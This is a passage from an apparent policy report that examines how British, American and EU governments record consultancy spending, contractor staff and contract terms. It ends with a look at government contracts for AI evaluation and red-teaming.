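For 13 years the Cabinet Office also got information from its own approval procedure. From 2010 departments needed its approval before spending £20,000 or more on consultancy or professional services, or signing a contract for nine months or longer. That year it also began to collect monthly data on consultants. Spending fell at first, but Foster (2016), in *Tackle surge in consultancy spend with better workforce planning, PAC tells departments*, reported that spending on consultants and temporary staff was creeping up again. Preparations for leaving the European Union and then the pandemic increased spending further. In 2022 the Cabinet Office extended central approval to temporary workers who cost £1,000 a day or more.

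By December 2022 Cabinet Office officials were reviewing 416 requests a quarter for consultancy and professional services. The government withdrew this control in early 2023. The auditors attribute the withdrawal to the administrative burden on departments, and Little told the committee that the aim was to speed up decisions. She also doubted that the control had done much good. Nearly every request, she said, came so late that officials had little choice but to approve it. She argued that the procedure had weakened the accountability of the departments' top officials.

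The figures don't show whether her view is right. All four totals were higher in 2022–23 than in 2017–18, and the control was in force for nearly all of that time, but spending might have grown faster without it. If Little is right about the timing of requests, the control would have worked better with an earlier deadline, but that isn't a reason to have no control.

When the control ended, the Cabinet Office also relaxed its rules on data collection, so it could no longer see purchases before they happened. This loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because National Audit Office reports from 2010, 2016 and 2019 had already found that the data reaching the Cabinet Office were inconsistent. The remaining central checks cover commercial contracts of every kind above £20 million.

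The approval rules of late 2024 require a top official or a minister to sign off larger consultancy contracts. The Cabinet Office told departments to set up these controls themselves, rather than bringing back the central procedure, and to follow the Consultancy Playbook and buy through the Crown Commercial Service's frameworks. A department that does not comply must explain why. The health department, for example, reviews every consultancy proposal worth £10,000 or more, and sends those worth at least £100,000 to a special panel. The energy department, which spent £160 million on consultants in 2024–25, applies the same approval thresholds to consultancy and professional services because the two are hard to tell apart. This removes one reason to mislabel a contract, since calling consultancy "professional services" would not avoid approval.

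### The £550 million savings target

The Chancellor's plan to halve consultancy spending began with a target of saving £550 million in 2024–25. Civil Service World's *Consultancy spend* reports that the government beat this target, citing figures that Little sent to the Public Accounts Committee. Departments spent £910.6 million on consultancy from July 2024 to March 2025, which was £602.7 million less than the just over £1.5 billion they had planned to spend.

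The reported saving depends on the plans. Planned spending of £1.5 billion over nine months is equivalent to about £2 billion a year. That is roughly 50% more than the official totals for 2022–23, and more than either official source recorded in any year from 2017–18 to 2022–23. Departments may have been planning a steep rise, or their plans may have included work that would be categorised differently in their accounts. A department can also report a large saving without changing what it buys by submitting an inflated plan.

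The saving looks much smaller when measured against past spending. Departments spent £910.6 million in nine months. At the 2022–23 rate, they would have spent about £1 billion on either official measure, so the saving is roughly £100 million, or about a tenth. This comparison assumes that spending is even across the year, and it leaves out 2023–24, when spending may have been higher. The fall would also be larger after adjusting for inflation. But the official totals give no evidence that past spending was high enough for a saving of £600 million.

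Cancelling a planned contract saves money the department would otherwise have spent, so the claim is not false. But it is a claim about budgets, and the promise was to halve spending. Little told the committee that she was halving a figure of £1.3 billion, so departments should be spending about £650 million a year once they meet the target, which was due in 2025–26. In the nine months to March 2025 they were spending at a rate of about £1.2 billion a year.

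### The committee's report and the government's reply

In conclusions published on 11 March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee found that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury lacked accurate data on consultancy spending and that the government "therefore cannot set meaningful targets" (Markson, 2026, *MPs express doubts over plan to halve consultancy spend*). The claim about targets goes a little too far, because a measure that misses a third of all consultancy can still show whether spending has halved, provided it misses the same third every year. But comparisons are difficult because the definitions and the treatment of particular contracts have changed.

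The committee also concluded that departments were not following the Cabinet Office's definitions and instructions, and that the Cabinet Office could not show that halving consultancy spending was an effective way to cut total spending on outside suppliers. In May 2026 the government accepted all five of the committee's recommendations, but in some cases offered less than the committee had asked for.

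The committee wanted to see what each department spent with individual contractors, by type of service. The Cabinet Office instead asked departments for their ten largest suppliers in each of three categories: consultancy, professional services and contingent labour. If a supplier is in the top ten for one category, the department must also report what it spent with that supplier in the other two. This is useful because it would show if payments to a large firm moved from consultancy to professional services while the total stayed the same. The request doesn't cover suppliers outside all three top tens, which would probably include most small specialist firms, such as one hired for a single AI test. Departments also still sort their spending into categories using their own codes.

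The committee also asked which departments were failing to comply. The reply named none and referred to "some anecdotal evidence of issues rather than systemic non-compliance". The Cabinet Office commissioned the Government Internal Audit Agency to check whether 15 organisations with significant consultancy spending followed the definitions and had put the required controls in place. This is probably the most valuable of the commitments, because auditors can read the contracts and compare the work with how it was classified. The reply gave autumn 2026 as the date for this recommendation.

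On 17 June, the committee's chair wrote to the Cabinet Office about the reply (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office*, 2026). Forzani's letter of 31 July included the professional services figures that the committee had requested, covering 2022–23 to 2024–25, and a second annex that lists the top ten suppliers by department (Cabinet Office, *Annex 2 to the letter from the Government Chief Commercial Officer*, 2026). The figures can help to show whether consultancy spending moved into the professional services category, but only 2024–25 falls within the period of the savings target.

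The new Consultancy Playbook, which is meant to include guidance on consultants' use of AI, is late. The 2022 edition still refers readers to the defunct Government Consulting Hub. Forzani told the committee in December 2025 that a new edition would probably appear by the end of March 2026, and the government moved the date to July in its reply in May. Neither the new edition nor the internal auditors' findings seem to have appeared by late November 2026.

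Better labels may not be enough if the accounting systems cannot store them. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that ministers declined in October to publish yearly figures for digital and data projects because existing financial systems do not allow it, but said they would consider how to improve this "over time". None of the four national totals separates spending on tests of AI systems, a much narrower category, from other work.

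## How contractors' staff are counted

Even a correct spending total does not show how many people did the work or what they did. The United States has tried to record both since 2008, when Congress told the Department of Defense to compile a service contract inventory, a yearly list of its service contracts and the contractor staff who worked on them. In December 2009, Congress gave civilian agencies a similar duty. But officials calculated many of the staff numbers in the defence inventories from spending instead of counting people.

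### What the two statutes require

Congress wanted the inventories to help officials decide which work should go to civil servants, military personnel or contractors. It also wanted to keep contractors out of "inherently governmental" functions, which only government employees may perform, such as binding the government to a contract. The duty to compile the defence inventory is now in section 4505 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, and the civilian duty is in section 743 of a spending act for 2010. GSA, the agency that handles much of the federal government's buying, reprinted section 743 in July 2026 together with proposals to amend it.

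| | Defence | Civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Purchases above $3 million in four groups of services | Typically about 80,000 service contracts a year, each worth $150,000 or more |
| Function | Functions and missions that the contractor performs | Services bought and their role in achieving the agency's objectives |
| Money | Total value of the purchase and source of funds | Amounts obligated and invoiced, and source of funds |
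| Staff | Full-time equivalents for direct labour, with estimates allowed if data are unavailable | Full-time equivalents for direct labour, including subcontractors' employees |
| Where staff work | Not on the statute's list | Required |
| Publication | Summary to Congress only | Full inventory open to the public |

Obligated money is what an agency has committed itself to pay, and invoiced money is what the contractor has billed. An agency can obligate the whole price of a contract in September for work that runs through the following year. Direct labour means the hours people spend on the contract's own tasks, excluding the time of the firm's general managers and bookkeepers.

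The defence inventory used to cover service purchases above about $150,000, and the department had to publish it. In December 2016 Congress raised the threshold to $3 million, limited the data to four groups of services and stopped requiring the department to publish the inventory. *DOD Contracted Services* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that an inventory with only the minimum information would have covered about 2% of service purchases and about 30% of the money spent on them in the fiscal year that ended in September 2016. A single test of an AI model would probably cost far less than $3 million and so be left out.

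The summary that Congress now receives covers two kinds of contract. Under staff augmentation contracts, which are much like contingent labour in Britain, a contractor's staff work in a government workspace, either full-time or on a permanent part-time basis. The second kind is for work close to inherently governmental functions. A red-teamer who works from the contractor's own office would not be counted in the summary unless officials classed the contract as the second kind.

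The civilian inventories started with gaps. GAO found that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects them, had deferred some of the required data for 49 agencies in fiscal 2011.

### The Army's count of hours

The Army developed its own reporting system in 2005, three years before Congress required a defence inventory. According to GAO's *DOD Inventory of Contracted Services* (2015), the contractor enters the hours of direct labour, their cost, the total invoiced, the function performed and the Army unit that receives the service. A contractor that provides two kinds of service, or works in two places, can enter a separate record for each. The number of full-time equivalents is the hours divided by a federal employee's working year, which was 2,096 hours in fiscal 2016.

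Suppose a firm spends 6,288 hours testing a chatbot for an Army hospital in Texas and 2,096 hours training staff to use it in Virginia. The firm enters two records, and the inventory shows three full-time equivalents for testing in Texas and one for training in Virginia.

Four full-time equivalents may be four people who work all year or 16 who work for three months. A trainee and a specialist also count the same. But the Army collects labour costs as well as hours, so an official can divide the costs by the hours to get a rough idea of how senior the staff were. The hours and costs together give the buyer some evidence of effort.

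Contractors supplied those hours themselves, and GAO did not check them independently. Some contractors report nothing. Army officials estimated that invoices in the system represented about 80% of the Army's spending on contracted services in fiscal 2016.

In November 2012 the Pentagon told all its components to make contractors report their hours, and the Navy and the Air Force built systems modelled on the Army's. Four years later, Navy officials estimated that their system included about 75% of the contracts it should have, while Air Force officials had no estimate for theirs.

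### Staff numbers calculated from money

Most other parts of the department relied mainly on the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's central database of contracts. Contracting officers enter the type of service and the money obligated. The database is older than the inventories and has many other uses. It holds no staff numbers and allows only one service code per contract action, for the main service. If a firm builds a chatbot for $2 million and tests it for $1 million under one contract, the database records the whole $3 million as software work and does not show the testing.

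To get a staff number from such a record, an official has to assume an hourly cost that covers overheads and profit as well as wages. Dividing the money by that cost gives the hours, and dividing the hours by 2,096 gives the full-time equivalents. For the $3 million contract, three different assumed costs give three different staff numbers.

| Assumed cost per hour | Estimated hours | Full-time equivalents |
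|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30,000 | 14.3 |
| $150 | 20,000 | 9.5 |
| $250 | 12,000 | 5.7 |

The same people do the same work in every row. The estimate also goes wrong if much of the money pays for something other than people. In a contract to test AI models, $1 million of the $3 million might pay for computing time. At $250 an hour, the remaining $2 million would pay for 3.8 full-time equivalents. The length of the working year matters much less. Using 2,080 hours, as GAO did for fiscal 2013, changes the result by less than 1%.

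The money reported per full-time equivalent also varies in the actual inventories. For fiscal 2016 the Army reported $31 billion and 157,000 full-time equivalents, or about $197,000 each. The Air Force's figures work out at about $199,000 each. The Navy reported a little over $6.5 billion and 45,000 full-time equivalents, or about $144,000 each. At the Navy's ratio, the Army's $31 billion would have paid for about 215,000 full-time equivalents. Some of the difference may arise because the departments buy different services. They also measure money differently, as the Army counts invoices and the Navy counts obligations.

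GAO's 2015 report gives the totals for the whole Department of Defense over seven years. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year | Full-time equivalents | Obligations (billions) | Money per full-time equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 655,000 | $127 | $194,000 |
| 2009 | 767,000 | $155 | $202,000 |
| 2010 | 623,000 | $121 | $194,000 |
| 2011 | 710,000 | $145 | $204,000 |
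| 2012 | 670,000 | $129 | $193,000 |
| 2013 | 629,000 | $123 | $196,000 |
| 2014 | 641,000 | $131 | $204,000 |

The number of staff rose and fell by more than 100,000 from one year to the next, but the money per full-time equivalent hardly changed. This could happen if officials had calculated most of the staff numbers from the money, though stable labour costs could produce a similar pattern. GAO and defence officials agreed that comparisons between years need caution, because the department had changed its estimating formulas and its treatment of research contracts. Those changes may explain part of the apparent loss of 144,000 full-time equivalents between 2009 and 2010.

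A staff number calculated from spending gives a buyer no information beyond the spending figures themselves. It is also useless for the purpose that GSA considers most promising, which is that an agency could compare a contract's labour costs with the average for similar work and look more closely if they are much higher. If officials estimate hours by applying the same assumed cost to every contract of a given type, every contract will appear to cost exactly the average.

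### What the contractors do

Even when the hours are accurate, officials describe the work inconsistently. The statutes cover both inherently governmental functions and work "closely associated" with them, which contractors may do with extra supervision. GAO and OMB's procurement office identified 17 service codes that often include such work, among them professional and management support. In fiscal 2013 the Army reported that nearly 80% of the $9.7 billion it had obligated under these codes involved closely associated work. The Navy and the other defence agencies reported about 13% of $10.7 billion. The Air Force, which accounted for about a fifth of the department's obligations for contracted services, failed for the second year in a row to submit the required certification.

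The Navy may have hired contractors for different tasks. To check the reporting, GAO read the files of 28 contract actions from the three military departments and judged that at least 12 appeared to include closely associated work. Officials had identified one of the 12 before the award and two during the inventory review. GAO chose these contracts partly for their high value and because their codes made such work likely, so the proportions do not apply to all defence contracts. But they suggest that the figures are low partly because officials missed cases.

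GAO recommended that officials record, before awarding a contract, whether it includes closely associated work, and that reviewers pay more attention to the contracts most likely to include it. The department agreed. In its next report, in October 2016, GAO noted progress in the reviews but still found a large gap. In fiscal 2014 the department had obligated about $28 billion under the codes likely to include closely associated work, but its components had identified $10.8 billion.

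This classification could matter for evaluators. Under a 1998 statute on government activities, giving officials advice is not normally an inherently governmental function. But a firm that tests a system and recommends whether to adopt it may come close to making the decision, especially if nobody in the agency can judge whether the test was sound.

Civilian agencies have had similar trouble counting contractors' staff. GAO concluded in 2014 that the intelligence agencies' inventory of "core" contractors, who directly support the agencies' own work, was not reliable enough to show how much the agencies depended on them.

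### Why officials made little use of the inventories

Since the end of 2011, the military departments have also had to have a plan, with a way to enforce it, for using the inventory when they decide on staffing and budgets. GAO found in November 2014, October 2016 and March 2018 that they generally had no such plans. For its 2018 report, GAO examined 14 Army, Navy and Air Force guidance documents on staffing and budgets. Only two included instructions to use the inventory in these decisions, and both were Army memoranda, from 2009 and 2010, on bringing contracted work back in-house.

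One reason is that the data arrive late. The department had to send Congress the inventory for fiscal 2015 by 30 June 2016 but sent it on 20 September. The summary for fiscal 2016 was due on 30 June 2017 and arrived in February 2018. Air Force officials told GAO that they had started planning the 2020 budget in early fiscal 2018, when the latest available inventory was for 2015. The figures would have been four years old before the Air Force could spend any of the 2020 money. Officials also wanted information on contracts they were planning, but the inventory covers only past work.

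Another reason is that no military department had a permanent official in charge. GAO had recommended in 2014 that each department name an official to lead the work across its staffing, budget and purchasing offices, and the Pentagon agreed. By January 2018 the Army and the Navy had not done so, and the Air Force had only an interim official. Navy officials said they could not agree on how senior the person should be.

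The Army, whose inventory came mainly from contractors' own reports, benefited most from it. Its staffing officials told GAO that the inventory was the only detailed source for the legally required analysis of the contractor workforce. They could use it to compare contract costs with in-house costs and to answer questions from Congress. Navy, Air Force and budget officials used the inventories to estimate the number of contractor staff in the annual budget request.

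In reply to the 2018 report, the Pentagon said it was committed to improving how it collects and analyses the data. It called the inventory "an effective tool" for checking that contractors do not do work reserved for government and assessing how much the department relies on them. It also pointed to other measures, including boards that review proposed service contracts before the department signs them. GAO made no new recommendations because seven of its 18 earlier ones were still open.

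Boards that review proposed contracts can influence a decision, unlike an inventory, which describes purchases the department has already made. But a board needs to know how many hours similar work took last time, and without records it has to rely on the contractor's proposal.

### The requirement in 2026

The defence duty is still in force. In July 2026, the copy of section 4505 on CustomsMobile, an unofficial website for the federal code, listed no amendment after one in December 2024 that only removed a cross-reference. The section still requires departments to use the inventory to comply with a budget provision that Congress repealed in 2021. Another section, also on CustomsMobile, requires the department's budget for services to take account of the inventory review.

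GSA's July 2026 proposals would keep the civilian inventory but drop two yearly reports. One is OMB's report to Congress on the inventories, and the other is each agency's account of what it did after reviewing its contracts, including any work it moved to federal employees. GSA argues that the second report takes the about 55 participating agencies a lot of effort for little value, because they have reported only a small number of such moves over the years. Congress did not enact a similar proposal in 2025.

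The number of moves may be low because contractors rarely do work that belongs in government, or because the reviews rarely find it when they do. The 28 defence contracts that GAO examined make the second explanation plausible, though the civilian reviews may be better. Under the proposal, agencies would still have to review their contracts but would no longer have to report what they did as a result.

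A rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for buying, could have a larger effect on the data. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* that officials replaced each part of the regulation with interim text in fiscal 2025 and then began to propose permanent rules. The proposal that covers contractor reporting came out in June 2026, and the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, gave 23 July as the deadline for comments. The government also proposes to merge the paperwork approval for this part of the regulation with the one for reports on executive pay and subcontracts (Federal Register, 2026).

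Another law firm's account, Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, explains that the proposal would exempt contracts for commercial products and services from the two clauses on service contract reporting. This would spare contractors some paperwork but leave the statute unchanged. Agencies would still have to report to OMB the number and location of contractors' staff, but for commercial contracts they could no longer use the standard clauses to collect the hours worked. They would have to ask each contractor separately or estimate from spending, and the civilian statute, unlike the defence one, has no provision for estimates.

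Evaluation contracts could easily fall under the exemption, because a firm that sells model testing to both private companies and agencies probably provides a commercial service. The proposal also conflicts with GSA's plan to look for waste by comparing labour costs, since that plan depends on contractors continuing to report their hours.

### What Britain records

The National Audit Office found in 2025 that the British government records what it spends on consultants but not how it uses them. To find out how many hours of consultants' time it bought last year, a ministry would have to go back to individual contracts and invoices, which may not show any hours for fixed-price work.

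Departments' annual reports count one group of outside workers, the highly paid "off-payroll" people who work for a department without being on its payroll, often through their own companies. Tables in the reports show how many there are and how long they have been there. The tables exist mainly because of concern about whether these workers pay the right tax, so they do not record hours or tasks. They normally leave out the employees of a consultancy firm that delivers a project, because those people are on the firm's own payroll. A freelance red-teamer who joins the welfare ministry's security team at a high daily rate would therefore be counted as one worker, while three people whom a firm sends to test the ministry's chatbot would not be counted.

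## What public contract records show about terms and subcontractors

The contract for the welfare ministry's chatbot test would show details that spending totals and staff counts leave out, such as what the firm must deliver, how the ministry will judge the work and whether the firm may subcontract it. Since February 2025, the *Procurement Act 2023* has required most British public bodies to publish a notice at each stage of a purchase and the text of most contracts worth more than £5 million. The European Union (EU) and the United States have no general duty to publish contract texts, but their records contain more about subcontractors.

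### One contract through the British notices

In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre is to support the development of tests for AI systems, especially highly capable ones. The contract runs for four years from 1 April 2026 and is worth £10.5 million before tax.

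DSIT chose NPL without competition. Before a direct award, a public body has to publish a transparency notice that gives the legal ground and the reason it applies. DSIT published its notice for this contract, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), on 7 January. The reason it gave was "the absence of competition for technical reasons and the lack of reasonable alternatives", which repeats the legal ground without explaining the technical reasons. DSIT gave a fuller explanation for a smaller NPL contract a few months earlier. *Supply of Semiconductor Metrology NMI* (2025) explains that an international treaty provides for one national measurement institute per country, and that NPL is Britain's.

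The contract award notice followed 31 minutes later. Despite its name, this notice announces only that the public body intends to sign. It starts a standstill of at least eight working days, during which competitors can object. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway, official guidance recommends publishing the transparency notice as soon as officials decide on a direct award, so that any challenge comes when it is less disruptive. Because DSIT published both notices on the same morning, competitors had only the standstill, which ended on 16 January, in which to object.

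The supplier's name also changed in those 31 minutes. The transparency notice names National Physical Laboratory Limited and DSIT's award notice names NPL Management Limited, but both give the same address and supplier number. Anyone who searches for only one exact name could miss a notice.

DSIT signed the contract on 21 January and published the contract details notice, which confirms the award, on 12 February, a week before the 30-day deadline. The government's *Guidance* on contract details notices allows 90 days for the contract itself, so DSIT had until 20 April to attach it. It had not done so by 11 March. The semiconductor contract was worth only £1.2 million, so DSIT did not have to publish it, but it attached a redacted copy anyway.

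For contracts above £5 million, the Act also requires at least three key performance indicators, unless officials consider them unsuitable. DSIT published a single entry, "Research outputs, Social Value", that combines four minimum counts. NPL must produce three research outputs a year, run three collaborative projects or industry events in total, and hold three other events a year. The number of training and outreach events "must exceed 3 or more", so the minimum could be three or four. NPL will receive about £2.6 million a year and could probably meet all four targets with a small part of it. Targets this low are unlikely to draw effort away from other work, but NPL's scores will not measure the quality of the tests it develops. The contract may contain better indicators, since officials only have to describe the three most important ones in the notice.

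The Act's duties continue after a contract is signed. The solicitors Calder, Fletcher and Foster (2025) report in *Procurement Act 2023* that the duty to publish performance assessments began in January 2026 and the duty to publish payments above £30,000 in April.

| Publication | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency notice (direct awards only) | Before the award | Supplier, legal ground and reason, any ground for excluding the supplier |
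| Contract award notice | Before signing, usually by at least eight working days | Intention to sign, supplier, value, planned dates |
| Contract details notice | Within 30 days of signing | Maximum value, dates, confirmation that officials assessed conflicts of interest; above £5 million, the main performance indicators or the reason for having none |
| Contract text (above £5 million) | Within 90 days of signing | The contract as first signed, with any redactions |
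| Payment information | After payments above £30,000 | Details set by regulations |
| Contract performance notice | At least yearly if there are indicators, and after serious breaches | Assessment against the indicators |
| Contract change notice | Before most changes | The change and the reason for it |
| Changed contract (above £5 million) | Within 90 days of the change | The new text or the details of the change |
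| Contract termination notice | Within 30 days of the end | The end of the contract and its final value |

For "light touch" contracts, which are mostly for health, social and education services, officials have 120 days to publish the details notice and 180 to publish the text. Officials do not need to publish a change notice for any contract when they use an option that the original notice included. Suppose the welfare ministry signs a £1 million testing contract with an option to spend another £1 million on a second round. The original notice would give the value as £2 million, and the ministry could order the second round without publishing a change notice. Outsiders would have to work out whether it had done so from the payments or from the final value in the termination notice.

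### European and American records

EU governments publish award notices on the website Tenders Electronic Daily. For example, the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which recruits EU staff, published *Delivery of computer-based testing capacity and related services* (2025) for a platform on which job applicants take tests. As an EU body, EPSO follows the EU's own financial regulation instead of the directive that binds national governments, but the notice has the standard format. Eight firms bid and two won. The notice gives a maximum value of €16.7 million, although its estimate was €10.65 million. EPSO signed on 20 June 2025 and published the notice on 25 June.

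The American government records its contracts in the procurement database described earlier and publishes the data on USAspending.gov. Under a 2006 transparency law, main contractors must also report their larger subcontracts.

| Information | United Kingdom | European Union (national governments) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest central government service contract under the main rules | About £135,000 including tax | About €140,000 before tax | About $15,000 |
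| Deadline | 30 days after signing | 30 days after signing | Three working days to record the award; public access to defence data comes 90 days later |
| Supplier and value | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for a direct award | Written reason, before the award | Written reason | A code, and usually a separate written justification for larger contracts |
| Contract text | Above £5 million | No general duty | No general duty |
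| Performance | Yearly assessment above £5 million | No | Officials assess contractors but do not publish the results |
| Later changes | Notice before most changes | Notice for some changes | A new entry for each change |
| Subcontractors | Only those the supplier relied on to qualify | Expected share or value, where appropriate | Name and amount for direct subcontractors above a threshold |

The British rules would best serve a parliament that wanted to read the terms of a large evaluation contract, though it would learn more about which firms did the work from the American reports.

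### Redaction and exemptions

The contracts that British officials publish often have large gaps. In April 2024 DSIT hired the consultancy Capgemini to provide AI specialists for the AI Safety Institute, its unit for studying the risks of advanced AI, which has since become the AI Security Institute. The published call-off, DSIT's *Generative AI Delivery Partner*, gives the parties, the dates and the maximum price of £3.6 million before tax. (It gives £4.5 million including tax, although value added tax at 20% would bring the price to £4.32 million.)

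DSIT removed the description of the services, the limits on liability, the amount of insurance, part of the charging method and the names of the people involved. The contract's list of commercially sensitive information includes daily rates and the number of staff with specific skills. Another department would need these details to judge whether a similar offer was reasonable, and they are the closest the contract comes to evidence of effort.

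Even without redactions, the contract would reveal little about the work, because it leaves the specific services, charges and subcontractors to "statements of work" that the two sides agree later. A larger contract of this kind could probably satisfy the new duty to publish while its statements of work stayed private, because the duty applies to the contract as first signed. DSIT can find out much more, since Capgemini must include a detailed breakdown in each invoice and DSIT may ask for further documents. The redactions therefore do little to widen the gap between what DSIT and its contractor know, but they leave Parliament and other departments knowing much less than DSIT.

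Some redactions look careless. The published form for the AI Safety Institute's October 2024 order with Faculty Science, an AI company, includes the firm's registration number (AI Safety Institute, *AISI Safeguard Survey Partner*, 2024). In the form for another order, from December, DSIT (2024) withheld the supplier's registration number and the contract's start and end dates under a section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects personal information. But company registration numbers are already public, and it is hard to see how a contract's dates could be personal.

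These contracts predate the *Procurement Act 2023*, which sets a stricter test for withholding information. According to the official *Guidance Central Digital Platform and Publication of Information*, the earlier rules let a public body leave out of an award notice anything that would harm a firm's legitimate commercial interests. Under section 94 of the Act, the information must be commercially sensitive and there must also be an overriding public interest in withholding it. This should make it harder for officials to withhold daily rates just because a supplier asks. But they apply the test themselves, and outsiders cannot easily challenge a decision about information they have not seen.

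Officials may withhold anything if they are satisfied that this is necessary to safeguard national security, without balancing it against other interests. They can also exempt a whole contract from the Act on these grounds, so that it needs no notices at all. Tests of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon are obvious candidates for secrecy, but tests of a benefits chatbot are not, so one rule for all evaluation contracts would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others.

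Some contract details are confidential only temporarily. In December 2025 DSIT hired the research institute RAND Europe for six months to study the use of AI in critical infrastructure. DSIT's published order form, *Monitoring AI Adoption and Risks in Critical National Infrastructure* (2025), lists the technical bid and the cost breakdown as confidential for the duration of the contract, which was due to expire on 5 July 2026. Anyone who requests them now under the Freedom of Information Act should have a stronger case than before, though DSIT could still refuse.

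### Small, old and late contracts

Many current contracts still fall under the earlier rules. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *A review of the Procurement Act 2023* that a procurement begun before the Act took effect stays under the old law. RAND Europe's order came through an AI purchasing system that predates the Act. Orders through that system can therefore be exempt from the new duties on performance indicators and contract texts, even if officials sign them in 2026.

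Most of the duties also do not apply to small contracts. Below the threshold of about £135,000, a British department must still publish a short notice for purchases of £12,000 or more. For most other public bodies the minimum is £30,000. The notice has no fixed deadline and is due "as soon as reasonably practicable". NPL, which is both a public buyer and a government contractor, signed a one-day contract on 11 August 2025 for £30,499 including tax. Six weeks later it published the notice, NPL's *Consultancy Services* (2025), which describes the work as "Provision of Consultancy Services".

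If the welfare ministry's chatbot test cost £60,000, the same rules would apply. The ministry would have to publish a notice with the firm's name and the price, perhaps after the test was over, but not the contract or any performance indicators. Some departments publish more than they have to. For example, Contracts Finder, the government's other procurement website, has an entry for a £1.5 million order with Faculty, *AI Proof of Concept Services to Support EU Reset* (2025), with a redacted contract attached. The entry appeared the day after the award.

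Some public notices are hard to find. One 2025 award notice on Find a Tender is titled "67,472.48 (ex VAT)", and a transparency notice from February 2026 is titled "UK5 Notice Template", so a search by subject might miss both. The website keeps earlier versions of edited notices, so readers can see what has changed. In February 2026, for example, officials edited a notice that was nearly nine months old (DSIT (2025)).

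### Who does the work

Subcontracting makes it harder to tell from a contract record who did the work. In the United States, a main contractor must report only its direct subcontracts above a threshold, giving each subcontractor's name and the amount by the end of the following month. The threshold was $25,000 at first, and officials have since raised it for inflation. If a firm hires a laboratory for $100,000 to help test an AI model, and the laboratory hires a biologist to write the questions, the firm's report includes the laboratory but not the biologist. Classified contracts are exempt.

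EU award notices show how much work contractors expect to subcontract, but not to whom. The notice for the EPSO contract, for example, gives the shares its two winners expected to subcontract, 10% and 27%, without naming the subcontractors. For services on a government site, the EU directive requires the main contractor to give the buyer its subcontractors' names, but the buyer does not have to publish them.

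British officials who run a competition must ask bidders whether they intend to subcontract, and check any intended subcontractors against a list of banned firms. They do not have to publish the answers. DSIT's order forms for RAND Europe and for Faculty's December contract both have "N/A" under key subcontractors. Under the Crown Commercial Service's standard terms, key subcontractors are mainly those who are essential to the work or receive more than a tenth of the charges, so an evaluator with a small part in a contract might not count. Both forms also include a standard supply-chain schedule, which usually requires the supplier to advertise subcontracts above £25,000 and publish the winner. The schedule covers only subcontracts that arise after signing, so a specialist the firm had already arranged to use need not appear.

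Frameworks run by third parties can hide the main specialist in the same way. The intermediary signs the contract with the department and places the work with a specialist firm, so the public record may contain only the intermediary's name. Officials told the National Audit Office that departments can use such frameworks to obscure the supplier, but did not say how often this happens. The auditors had already found that nobody knows how far departments use them to make direct awards. Under the new Act, *The Procurement Regulations 2024* require the notice for a call-off to identify the framework, and officials must explain any decision not to hold a further competition. Readers can at least see that an intermediary was involved, but they may still not learn which firm did the work.

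A subcontractor sometimes appears in its own notice because the main contractor is itself a public buyer. NPL's *Provision of Consultancy Services* (2025), published in December, records a £36,000 contract with the University of Edinburgh. Its only description of the work is "Sub-Contracted Advice", so readers cannot tell what the advice was about or which of NPL's own contracts it was for. If NPL buys outside help for the Centre for AI Measurement, similar notices may appear. A private consultancy in NPL's position would not have to publish such notices.

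**Experts chosen by the supplier.** The clearest example of a contract in which the named supplier finds the experts is the £720,000 award for the 2025–26 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research on AI risks. DSIT awarded it directly to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Officials wrote in the transparency notice, DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), that they needed an organisation able to "source, onboard, contract, employ and pay" the people who would produce the report, including technical specialists to write it, graphic designers and copy editors.

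DSIT chose Mila because of its link to the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom a minister had appointed. Bengio selects the writers and senior advisers. DSIT argued that they had to be accountable to him, and that only a contract through "Yoshua's organisation" could achieve this. This explanation is much fuller than the one for the Centre for AI Measurement, and it is reasonable, since Bengio and Mila are probably better judges of AI researchers than DSIT's buyers. But it also means that DSIT paid Mila to hire people whom its best-known scientist would choose. Officials confirmed that they had assessed conflicts of interest, but the rules do not require them to publish the assessment.

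The procurement notices name Mila and Bengio but none of the writers, and they do not show how many people Mila would hire or what it would pay them. The first edition of the report, from January 2025, lists its contributors, so their names are easy to find. A confidential test of an AI model has no such list, and the buyer might be the only public body that could ask for the names.

DSIT's award notice of 19 May 2025 gave 2 June as the earliest date for signing. If officials signed that day, the contract details notice was due by 1 July. On 14 November, the DSIT procurement page still listed only the two earlier notices. The public record did not show whether the notice was more than four months late, officials had signed later than planned, or they had not signed at all.

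## What is on record about AI evaluators and red-teamers hired by governments

The AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for the British government and buys some of that work from outside. Since autumn 2023 its parent department, DSIT, has announced at least 25 contracts for evaluations, red-teaming or closely related research. They are worth about £21 million at their latest published values, and two £5 million contracts make up nearly half of that. The total excludes the Capgemini contract for AI specialists and the Centre for AI Measurement. The notices usually give the winner, the contract's value and the procurement route. None of them gives the number of evaluators, their day rates or their findings.

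### Direct awards in the first months

The institute began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In September 2023 the taskforce hired Trail of Bits, an American security firm, to develop evaluations of what such models can do in cyberattacks. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) gives the price as £406,100. Its full title ends with "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", so there was presumably an earlier phase.

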